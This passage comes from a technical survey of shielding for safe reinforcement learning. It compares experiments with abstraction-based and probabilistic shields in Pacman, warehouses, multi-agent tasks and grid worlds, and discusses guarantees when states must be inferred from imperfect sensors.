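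CPO and PPO-Lagrangian seemed to learn the constraint, but neither optimised the reward in all the environments. Because such algorithms may struggle with strict limits, the researchers repeated the comparison with a limit of 0.5 and three runs instead of ten. In the small grid world and in media streaming, CPO reached the best policy and kept roughly to the limit, though it learned much more slowly than the shielded agent. PPO-Lagrangian did not converge in either environment. In the harder environments, both algorithms failed to converge within a million steps.

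This comparison favours the shield because the shield starts with exact knowledge of the dangers, which the other algorithms have to learn by making mistakes. The results show how valuable that knowledge is, but not whether a shield would still perform better if an engineer first had to collect the knowledge from samples.

### Earlier experiments

The first shielding experiments for learning agents, in 2017, covered two grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and the Atari game Seaquest. The researchers supplied all the abstractions. The car's shield received only information about which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall, whereas the agent received the car's exact position and heading. In Seaquest, the agent steered a submarine using only screen images, but its shield read the depth, oxygen supply and number of rescued divers directly from the simulator.

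The shields prevented violations in all these tasks, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. Shielding did not change the Seaquest score but sped up learning in most of the other tasks. In one grid world, the agent found the best route only if it could submit three ranked actions and received no penalty for blocked ones. Otherwise it took a worse route, although the abstraction was the same.

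Jansen and colleagues moved to a larger Pacman game in 2018. Leaving out the dots Pacman collects reduced one of their mazes from about 10^50 states to about 10^12. They made this reduction by hand but learned the ghosts' behaviour by observing it in small mazes. To reduce the data needed, they recorded only Pacman's rough position relative to each ghost, such as near or far and north or south. They then computed the risk separately for each state, looking only ten steps ahead, which reduced the models to around a million states.

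They measured scores and wins over 300 training episodes. A win earned 500 points and being caught cost 500:

| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Wins without shield | Wins with shield | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 by 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% | 10 min |
| 17 by 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% | 18 min |
| 17 by 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% | 1 h 1 min |
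| 27 by 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% | 5 h 32 min |

The last row shows why a higher score is not evidence of safety. An episode ends when Pacman wins or gets caught, and with four ghosts practically every episode ended in a collision, with or without the shield. The shield only delayed the collision, which gave Pacman time to collect more dots. Jansen and colleagues explain that looking ten steps ahead is not enough to avoid being surrounded. Their shortcut of calculating the risk from each ghost separately may have contributed. The best escape from one ghost can lead towards another, so combining the separate results can understate the total risk.

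The same study included a warehouse where forklifts must not collide in narrow corridors, and varied how much of the map the shield covered. Without a shield, the learning forklift delivered all its packages in 16% of episodes. This rose to 31% when the shield covered the two crossings nearest the exit, 59% with four crossings and 71% with eight. Covering more than eight made little further difference because traffic concentrates near the exit.

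### Several agents and an automatic abstraction

In *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors*, El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León (2021) trained three agents to collect six flags in a building with surveillance cameras. The full system has about 820 million states, compared with 15,000 for a single agent. An expert provides the room layout, the labels and the range of each camera's detection probability. A program then builds the abstract model by splitting groups of states, much like Dean and Givan's algorithm.

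The program produces two versions of the model. The cautious version uses each camera's highest detection probability to check safety, while the optimistic one uses the lowest to estimate performance. El Mqirmi and colleagues generated 1,000 joint plans at random and found exactly one that met all their requirements. The agents then learned to carry out this plan. During training, a shield blocked any action that departed from the plan and penalized the agent.

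With the shield, the agents never entered an unsafe state in training. Without it, they did so in 61% of episodes. "Unsafe" here means any departure from the chosen plan, so the figure is not the share of episodes in which a camera caught an agent. After training, El Mqirmi and colleagues switched the shield off and measured the finished policies:

| Measure | Abstract model | Trained with shield | Trained without shield |
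|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 caught | 0.297 | 0.118 | 0.126 |
| Agent 3 caught | 0.176 | 0.052 | 0.053 |
| All agents reach the goal | 0.839 | 0.838 | 0.829 |
| Total reward | 7.80 | 7.70 | 7.55 |

The real risks were less than half those in the cautious model, because agents can often cross a camera's view partly hidden. The two sets of trained agents were about equally safe at the end, so the shield's benefit came during training. But both sets had learned the same plan, so the experiment does not measure how much reward the agents lost by committing to one plan out of a thousand random ones, when a better safe plan may exist.

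### Measuring lost reward

Most of these studies compare a shielded agent with an unshielded one. The unshielded agent may earn reward by breaking the rules or lose reward by crashing, so this comparison doesn't isolate the reward lost to shielding, which is the difference between the reward of the best safe policy and that of the shielded agent.

The 2026 experiments come closer by using the shield with known probabilities as a reference. This comparison measures the reward lost to sampling error, but not the reward lost to the abstraction if the reference shield uses the same abstraction, as it almost certainly must in Pacman. The alternative streaming task would have been the right place to measure the loss from abstraction, because it violates conditional determinism. A shield on all 44,440 states would have been feasible, since the 2025 method handled more than 100,000, and comparing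 it with the shield on 2,222 states would have shown how much reward is lost by dropping the buffer level.

*AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) compares its agents with the best safe policy in three small tasks. It assumes that an expert supplies an exact abstract model of everything relevant to safety, while the agent has to learn the rest. The safety limit applies to the expected cost of an episode, not the probability of a violation.

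One of the tasks closely resembles the two-state counterexample to completeness. The first step leads to state s₁ with probability 0.9 and to s₂ with probability 0.1, and the abstraction merges the two. In either state, action a has a cost of 1 and action b has none. Action a earns a point only in s₁, and b earns one only in s₂. The expected cost may be at most 0.1, which in this task is the same as a 10% chance of incurring the cost. Three kinds of policy then have different best returns:

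- The best safe policy always plays b in s₂ and plays a in s₁ with probability 1/9. It earns 0.20.
- A shield that gives the merged state a budget of 0.1 lets the agent play a with probability at most 0.1 in s₁. The agent can still always play b in s₂, so it earns 0.19.
- A policy that cannot tell the two states apart plays a with probability 0.1 in both and earns 0.18.

The budget-based shield appeared after the work of Simão and colleagues, so they did not test it. Their method recovers the full 0.20 by learning how the concrete system behaves. It computes a policy for the concrete states and checks the policy's cost under every set of transition probabilities that fits the data. If the cost could exceed the limit, the program lowers its target and tries again. If no policy passes, the agent uses the abstract policy, which is safe but earns less.

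In 100 runs, this method stayed within the cost limit from the first episode and eventually reached the best safe return. A simpler version, which checked the policy but never lowered the target, used the abstract policy throughout. A third version aimed for 90% of the permitted cost from the start. It switched to the concrete policy after about 500 episodes, but its return stayed below the optimum.

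Simão and colleagues narrowed the confidence intervals for these experiments, so their theorem's confidence level does not apply to the safety of the learned policies. The method also has to keep statistics and solve a linear program for all the concrete states. This is easy for six states but impossible for the trillion states of Pacman, where the abstraction is meant to avoid this work.

In a second task, a walk along a cliff, the abstract model contained the full state. An algorithm without prior safety knowledge exceeded the cost limit for hundreds of episodes. The safe agent never did, and it also lost less reward while learning, because a good policy stays away from the edge anyway. Whether a shield raises or lowers reward thus depends heavily on how the task combines safety and reward. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise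 reports that safety can reduce the return when risky behaviour is rewarded.

### The cost of building a shield

The 2017 shields took at most two seconds to compute. In the probabilistic Pacman games of 2018, computing a shield took between ten minutes and five and a half hours on one processor core, though the computation can run on several cores in parallel.

Estimating a shield's probabilities by sampling can take more simulator steps than training the agent. The small Pacman model has 4,624 states and five actions. At 20,000 samples for each state-action pair, the simulator has to produce 462 million transitions before training starts. By comparison, the agent on the larger map in the 2025 study trained for 500,000 steps. Sampling on this scale is practical only if simulated steps take little compute and the simulator can start from any chosen state.

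These figures don't include the time people spend deciding what to leave out and writing the model. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces that work with software that generates the model from a grid world's code. The user specifies the safety property and does not have to write or inspect the model. In a test with slippery ground and lava, shielded agents with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 had few violations and earned a high reward early in training. An unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava until the end of training. Generating the model from code removes one source of human error, but it requires an environment that exists as code.

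### Experiments with wrong models

A model can be wrong because its probabilities are inaccurate or because its map merges states that differ in risk. The 2026 point-estimate shields test the effect of inaccurate probabilities. None of the five studies by Jansen, Simão, El Mqirmi, Hamel-De le Court and their colleagues includes a shield deliberately built on an invalid map. Simão and colleagues left approximate abstractions to future work.

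Shields that learn their model during training provide indirect evidence, because their early models are poor. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* tested 21 configurations of such a shield with 100 runs each. In most environments, the learned shield led to about as many violations as a shield with the true model. The first update usually changed the shield most, so the agent's environment was suddenly, in effect, a different one.

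*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) replaced the hand-made abstraction with a learned latent model. Its shield reduced violations in a grid world and a driving task near a cliff. Shielding at the wrong time could harm the agent's performance, probably because an untrained model blocks actions more or less arbitrarily. Introducing the shield on a schedule counteracted this.

Brorholt and colleagues varied the quality of a worst-case abstraction more directly, and a crude version of their bouncing-ball shield proved unsafe.

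A researcher could easily test an invalid map in the alternative streaming task by merging danger levels 19 and 20, giving the shield the average probabilities and letting the agent see the exact level. The shield would then underestimate the risk of "fast" at level 20 by half.

Such a test could still miss the error if the agent had no reason to choose "fast" at that level. A soundness theorem covers every permitted policy, but ordinary training explores only those that seem to earn reward. A more demanding experiment would reward the agent for causing violations. Even this agent could not exceed p under a sound shield, but it would look for any states where a flawed shield's model understates the risk.

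### From simulators to physical robots

All the experiments compared here ran in software, including those with robots, cars and forklifts. In a simulator, the designer can read the true transition rules from the code and give the shield the exact abstract state at every step. A physical forklift may brake less well on a wet floor or respond late to a command. If the model leaves out such a detail, the real probabilities can lie outside the sets the proof covers. Tests in a simulator that leaves out the same detail will not reveal the mistake, however many episodes the agent completes without a collision.

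## Guarantees and tests when the abstract state must be inferred from sensors

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' soundness proof, like others for shields, assumes that the shield receives the correct abstract state. Outside a simulator, a robot has to infer that state from sensor data such as camera images, usually with a neural network that sometimes gets it wrong.

### A collision under a sound shield

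Suppose a delivery robot comes to a junction where a crate blocks either the left or the right turn. The robot can turn left, turn right or wait. The shield uses an exact model, in which turning towards the crate causes a collision and the other two actions are harmless. The crate is on the left, but the classifier reports it on the right. The shield therefore permits a left turn and blocks a right turn. The robot turns left and hits the crate.

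The proof behind the shield is still correct, because it only shows that turning left is safe when the crate is on the right. But the shield also blocked the turn that was actually free, so if the agent had detected the crate with its own sensor, it could have waited but not taken that turn.

If the shield guarantees a risk of at most p over T steps when all readings are correct, and the probability of a misreading at each step is at most e whatever happened before, then the risk over T steps is at most p + T·e. This bound has the same form as the one for approximate models. It holds because the run is identical to one without mistakes until the first misreading.

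Most misreadings are less harmful than this bound allows, but the delivery robot comes close to the worst case. If the classifier errs at 2% of junctions and the robot always takes the permitted turn, the probability that it hits a crate within 50 junctions is 0.64.

### Irrelevant and hidden details

An exact quotient and a sensor both lose information, but only the sensor can lose information that affects risk. Pacman's exact quotient drops only the coins, which cannot change the risk of a move. But if fog hides the ghost, Pacman might know only that the ghost is in one of two corridors. The same move may be harmless if the ghost is in one corridor and fatal if it is in the other, so no single risk is right for both cases, as with an invalid merge.

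Sensor readings can also be random. When a crate is on the left, the sensor may read "left" at one moment and "right" the next, so the readings do not sort states into fixed groups as an observation map does.

If an exact quotient lacks conditional determinism, the agent can lose reward, but it still observes the full state and the shield remains sound. In the fog, the ghost's position is hidden from both the agent and the shield, and this missing information affects safety.

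The standard model for this situation is a partially observable MDP (POMDP). It adds to an MDP a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state. The agent receives only the observations and must use their history to narrow down the current state.

### Keeping every possible state

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) combined a shield for POMDPs with deep reinforcement learning. The shield keeps a belief support, the set of all states that fit the history of actions and observations. After each step, it finds every state that the last action could have led to from the current set, then removes those that cannot produce the new observation. This requires knowing which transitions and observations are possible, but not how likely they are.

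The guarantee is that the agent never enters a bad state and eventually reaches a goal with probability 1. A belief support is winning if some policy achieves both, whichever state in the support is the true one. The shield permits an action only if every belief support that could result from it is winning.

This rule takes later steps into account. If the delivery robot could not wait at the junction and its camera did not work there, neither turn would be safe for both positions of the crate, so the shield would have to stop the robot before it entered the junction.

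The requirement includes the goal because a shield that only avoids bad states can let the agent reach a situation where the shield must block every action. But the shield cannot make the agent go to the goal. An agent that keeps trying all permitted actions will get there eventually, but the theorem gives no limit on how long this takes.

If the task is only to avoid unsafe states, the model may include extra transitions but must not omit real ones, as in other worst-case proofs. If the task is to reach a goal, the model's transitions must be exact. Omitting a possible observation is as dangerous as omitting a real transition. For example, if the model treats the reading "right" as impossible when the crate is on the left, a single such reading removes the true state from the set of possible states, leaving the robot in the same situation as in the first example.

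Carr and colleagues tested the shield in six small grid worlds, with tasks such as reaching a goal without hitting moving robots or running out of fuel. The table gives the number of violations for the learning algorithm REINFORCE, averaged over the six tasks. Training lasted 5,000 episodes, each with at most one violation:

| Use of the shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
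|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out gradually after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

The zeros follow from the theorem, since the shield had a correct list of possible transitions and observations. The last row is more surprising, because the agents largely learned to behave safely on their own when the shield was withdrawn slowly. Carr and colleagues also gave some agents the belief support without the shield. This helped them learn faster but did not keep them safe, because the belief support included only the states they might be in, not what could happen next.

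In one task, the agent had to evade a pursuer that it could not always see. At one point the shield blocked two of the agent's moves, and the agent scanned to narrow down where the pursuer could be. The shield hardly improved learning in this task, because many of the actions it blocked would very rarely have led to a collision.

A belief support treats a remote possibility like a likely one, which can make the shield useless with a noisy sensor. If the delivery robot's classifier can err in either direction, both positions of the crate remain possible after any number of readings, so the shield never permits a turn. If the robot tracks probabilities instead, and both positions are equally likely at first, two matching readings from a classifier with a 2% error rate make the reported position 99.96% likely. This assumes that the errors are independent, but two nearly identical images may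 well mislead a neural network in the same way.

### Prediction sets instead of single estimates

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) replaces the classifier's single answer with a set of states. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets the size of such sets from data. In the method's standard form, an engineer runs the trained network on calibration images with known states and records the probability it gives to each image's true state. The engineer then picks a cutoff that this probability reaches in, say, 95% of the images, with a small correction for the finite sample. For a new image, the prediction set contains every state whose probability reaches the cutoff, which may be one state if the image is clear or several if it is ambiguous.

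The conformal shield is built from an ordinary shield that assumes perfect perception. The ordinary shield permits an action in a state if the agent could afterwards keep the probability of failing within the next five steps at or below a limit λ. The conformal shield permits only the actions that the ordinary shield permits in every state of the prediction set. If there are no such actions, the agent is stuck.

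Scarbro and colleagues prove a bound on the probability of failure over a whole run, but the proof assumes perfect perception, so the bound does not cover misread states. An agent that starts safely and never gets stuck fails within n steps with probability at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. Even with λ = 0.1, the strictest limit in their experiments, this bound is 0.96 after 30 steps.

For imperfect perception, Scarbro and colleagues aim for a local guarantee about one decision. With 95% coverage, a permitted action should have at least a 0.95 probability of leaving the agent in a position from which some policy can keep the risk within λ. The guarantee assumes that this policy will have perfect state information from then on. It does not bound the risk of a run in which the classifier continues to make mistakes, and they leave such a bound to future work.

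### When calibration data resemble deployment data

Even the local guarantee may not hold, because it depends on where the calibration images come from. The 95% is an average over images. It applies to a new image if that image and the calibration images are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent images from the same source are exchangeable.

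A controller can invalidate the prediction set's coverage guarantee by visiting places in different proportions from the calibration data. Suppose 4% of the calibration images show an aircraft near the edge of a taxiway, and the prediction set never contains the true state for those images. For the other 96%, it contains the true state 99% of the time, so average coverage is 95%. If the deployed controller spends 40% of its time near the edge, coverage falls to 59%, although neither the camera nor the network has changed.

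The shield adds to this problem because blocking actions changes where the aircraft goes. Scarbro and colleagues propose a loop in which engineers calibrate the network, run the shielded system in simulation, collect new images and calibrate again. They have not yet shown that the loop leads to the desired guarantee.

### What the taxiing experiment measured

In the experiment, Scarbro and colleagues used a simulated robot with a camera to represent an aircraft that has to follow the centre line of a taxiway. They placed the robot at random positions and collected 5,500 images, using 60% for training and 15% each for calibration and testing. The network had to recognise 15 states, which combine five sideways positions with three headings. The robot could go straight, left or right, and each action had a 10% chance of being replaced by one of the other two.

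The overall safety estimate combines a model of the robot's motion with how often each true state led to each prediction set in the test images. A verification program used this combined model to compute the probabilities of failing, getting stuck and completing up to 30 steps. The results are exact for the model, but its prediction-set frequencies come from about 55 test images per state. The model also draws a new prediction set at every step, whereas a real network may repeat a mistake while the view hardly changes.

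The conformal shield generally reduced failures compared with a baseline shield that relied on the network's single answer. With 95% coverage, it also completed more runs. At 99% and 99.5%, the prediction sets became so large that the robot often got stuck and completed fewer runs than with the baseline shield, which always permitted at least one action. Part of the reduction in failures therefore comes from runs that ended before they could fail.

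*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, a 2026 study by two members of the same group, measures this trade-off. It tested the conformal shield in 20-step runs with the 2025 perception data and a learned controller. At 99.5% coverage, 12.5% of runs failed, 85.5% got stuck and 2% finished. At 95% coverage, no run got stuck, but 75% failed.

Whether getting stuck is acceptable depends on the system. An aircraft on a taxiway can stop and call for help, but a controller balancing a pole can't stop without letting the pole fall.

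### Weighing states by probability

The 2026 study proposes a shield that uses both history and probabilities. The shield's model of motion is known, but the probability of each observation in each state has to be estimated from labelled data. Every estimate has a Clopper-Pearson interval around it, as the transition estimates do in the learned robust MDPs.

If the probabilities were known exactly, the shield could keep a single belief, which assigns a probability to each state, and update it by Bayes' rule. Because they are known only as intervals, many beliefs fit the same history, so the shield keeps an envelope, a set of beliefs guaranteed to contain them all. It permits an action if, under every belief in the envelope, a perfect-perception shield would permit that action with probability at least a threshold β.

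The study's small numerical example fits the delivery robot. Let the probability that the crate is on the right lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The classifier reports "right" with probability 0.7 to 0.9 if that is true and 0.2 to 0.4 if it is false. After the reading "right", the lowest possible belief is

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54,

and the highest, from the opposite ends of all three ranges, is 0.87. Turning left is safe only if the crate is on the right, so the shield permits it for β = 0.5 and blocks it for β = 0.6.

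If all the intervals are correct, the system stays safe for H steps with probability at least (βγ)^H, where γ is the lowest probability that an action permitted by the perfect-perception shield keeps the system in its safe set. Even with γ = 1, as in all four test tasks, the bound falls to 0.36 after 20 steps when β = 0.95. A 95% guarantee over 20 steps would need a β of about 0.997.

The study ran each shield 200 times per condition and reported the threshold with the fewest failures. The table shows the percentages of runs that failed, got stuck and finished, in that order, when the observation probabilities were drawn at random from within the intervals:

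| Task | States / observations | Belief support | Single belief | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing | 16 / 16 | 9 / 91 / 0 | 35.5 / 15.5 / 49 | 25.5 / 21.5 / 53 |
| Grid with obstacles | 50 / 3 | 1 / 99 / 0 | 16 / 52.5 / 31.5 | 5.5 / 80.5 / 14 |
| Pole on a cart | 82 / 82 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | Too slow |
| Grid with limited fuel | 344 / 29 | Too large | 0 / 84 / 16 | Too slow |

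The belief-support shield of Carr and colleagues blocked almost every action in the first two tasks. In the taxiing task, no belief support was winning. The shield should never fail with a correct model, so its few failures may come from the point estimates it relies on, which can treat a rare observation as impossible. The choice of shield made little difference in the pole task, where each observation nearly identifies the state.

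The envelope's advantage in the taxiing task is less certain than it appears in the table. Each percentage has a margin of error of about 6 or 7 points. In further taxiing runs, with observation probabilities chosen to cause failures, the best envelope setting failed in 27% of runs and the best single-belief setting in 29.5%. The envelope got stuck in 19.5% of those runs, compared with 0.5% for the single belief. The envelope also took 83 milliseconds per decision, while updating a single belief took about 9 microseconds.

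A trained agent solved the original fuel task almost perfectly, so the researchers removed the observations that revealed a crash or an empty tank. A shield with a single belief then avoided all failures in 200 runs but got stuck in 84% of them. A simpler shield that used only the latest observation, with a low threshold, finished 97% of runs and failed in 3%.

Estimating the observation probabilities separately for each state removes one weakness of conformal prediction, its sensitivity to how often each state occurs. If the aircraft spends more time near the edge, the classifier's error rate for that position stays the same, so the intervals remain valid. But rain or a dirty lens can change the error rates themselves, and the intervals then remain valid only if they contain the new rates. Collecting more images in sunshine makes this less likely, because it narrows the intervals around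 the error rates for sunny conditions.
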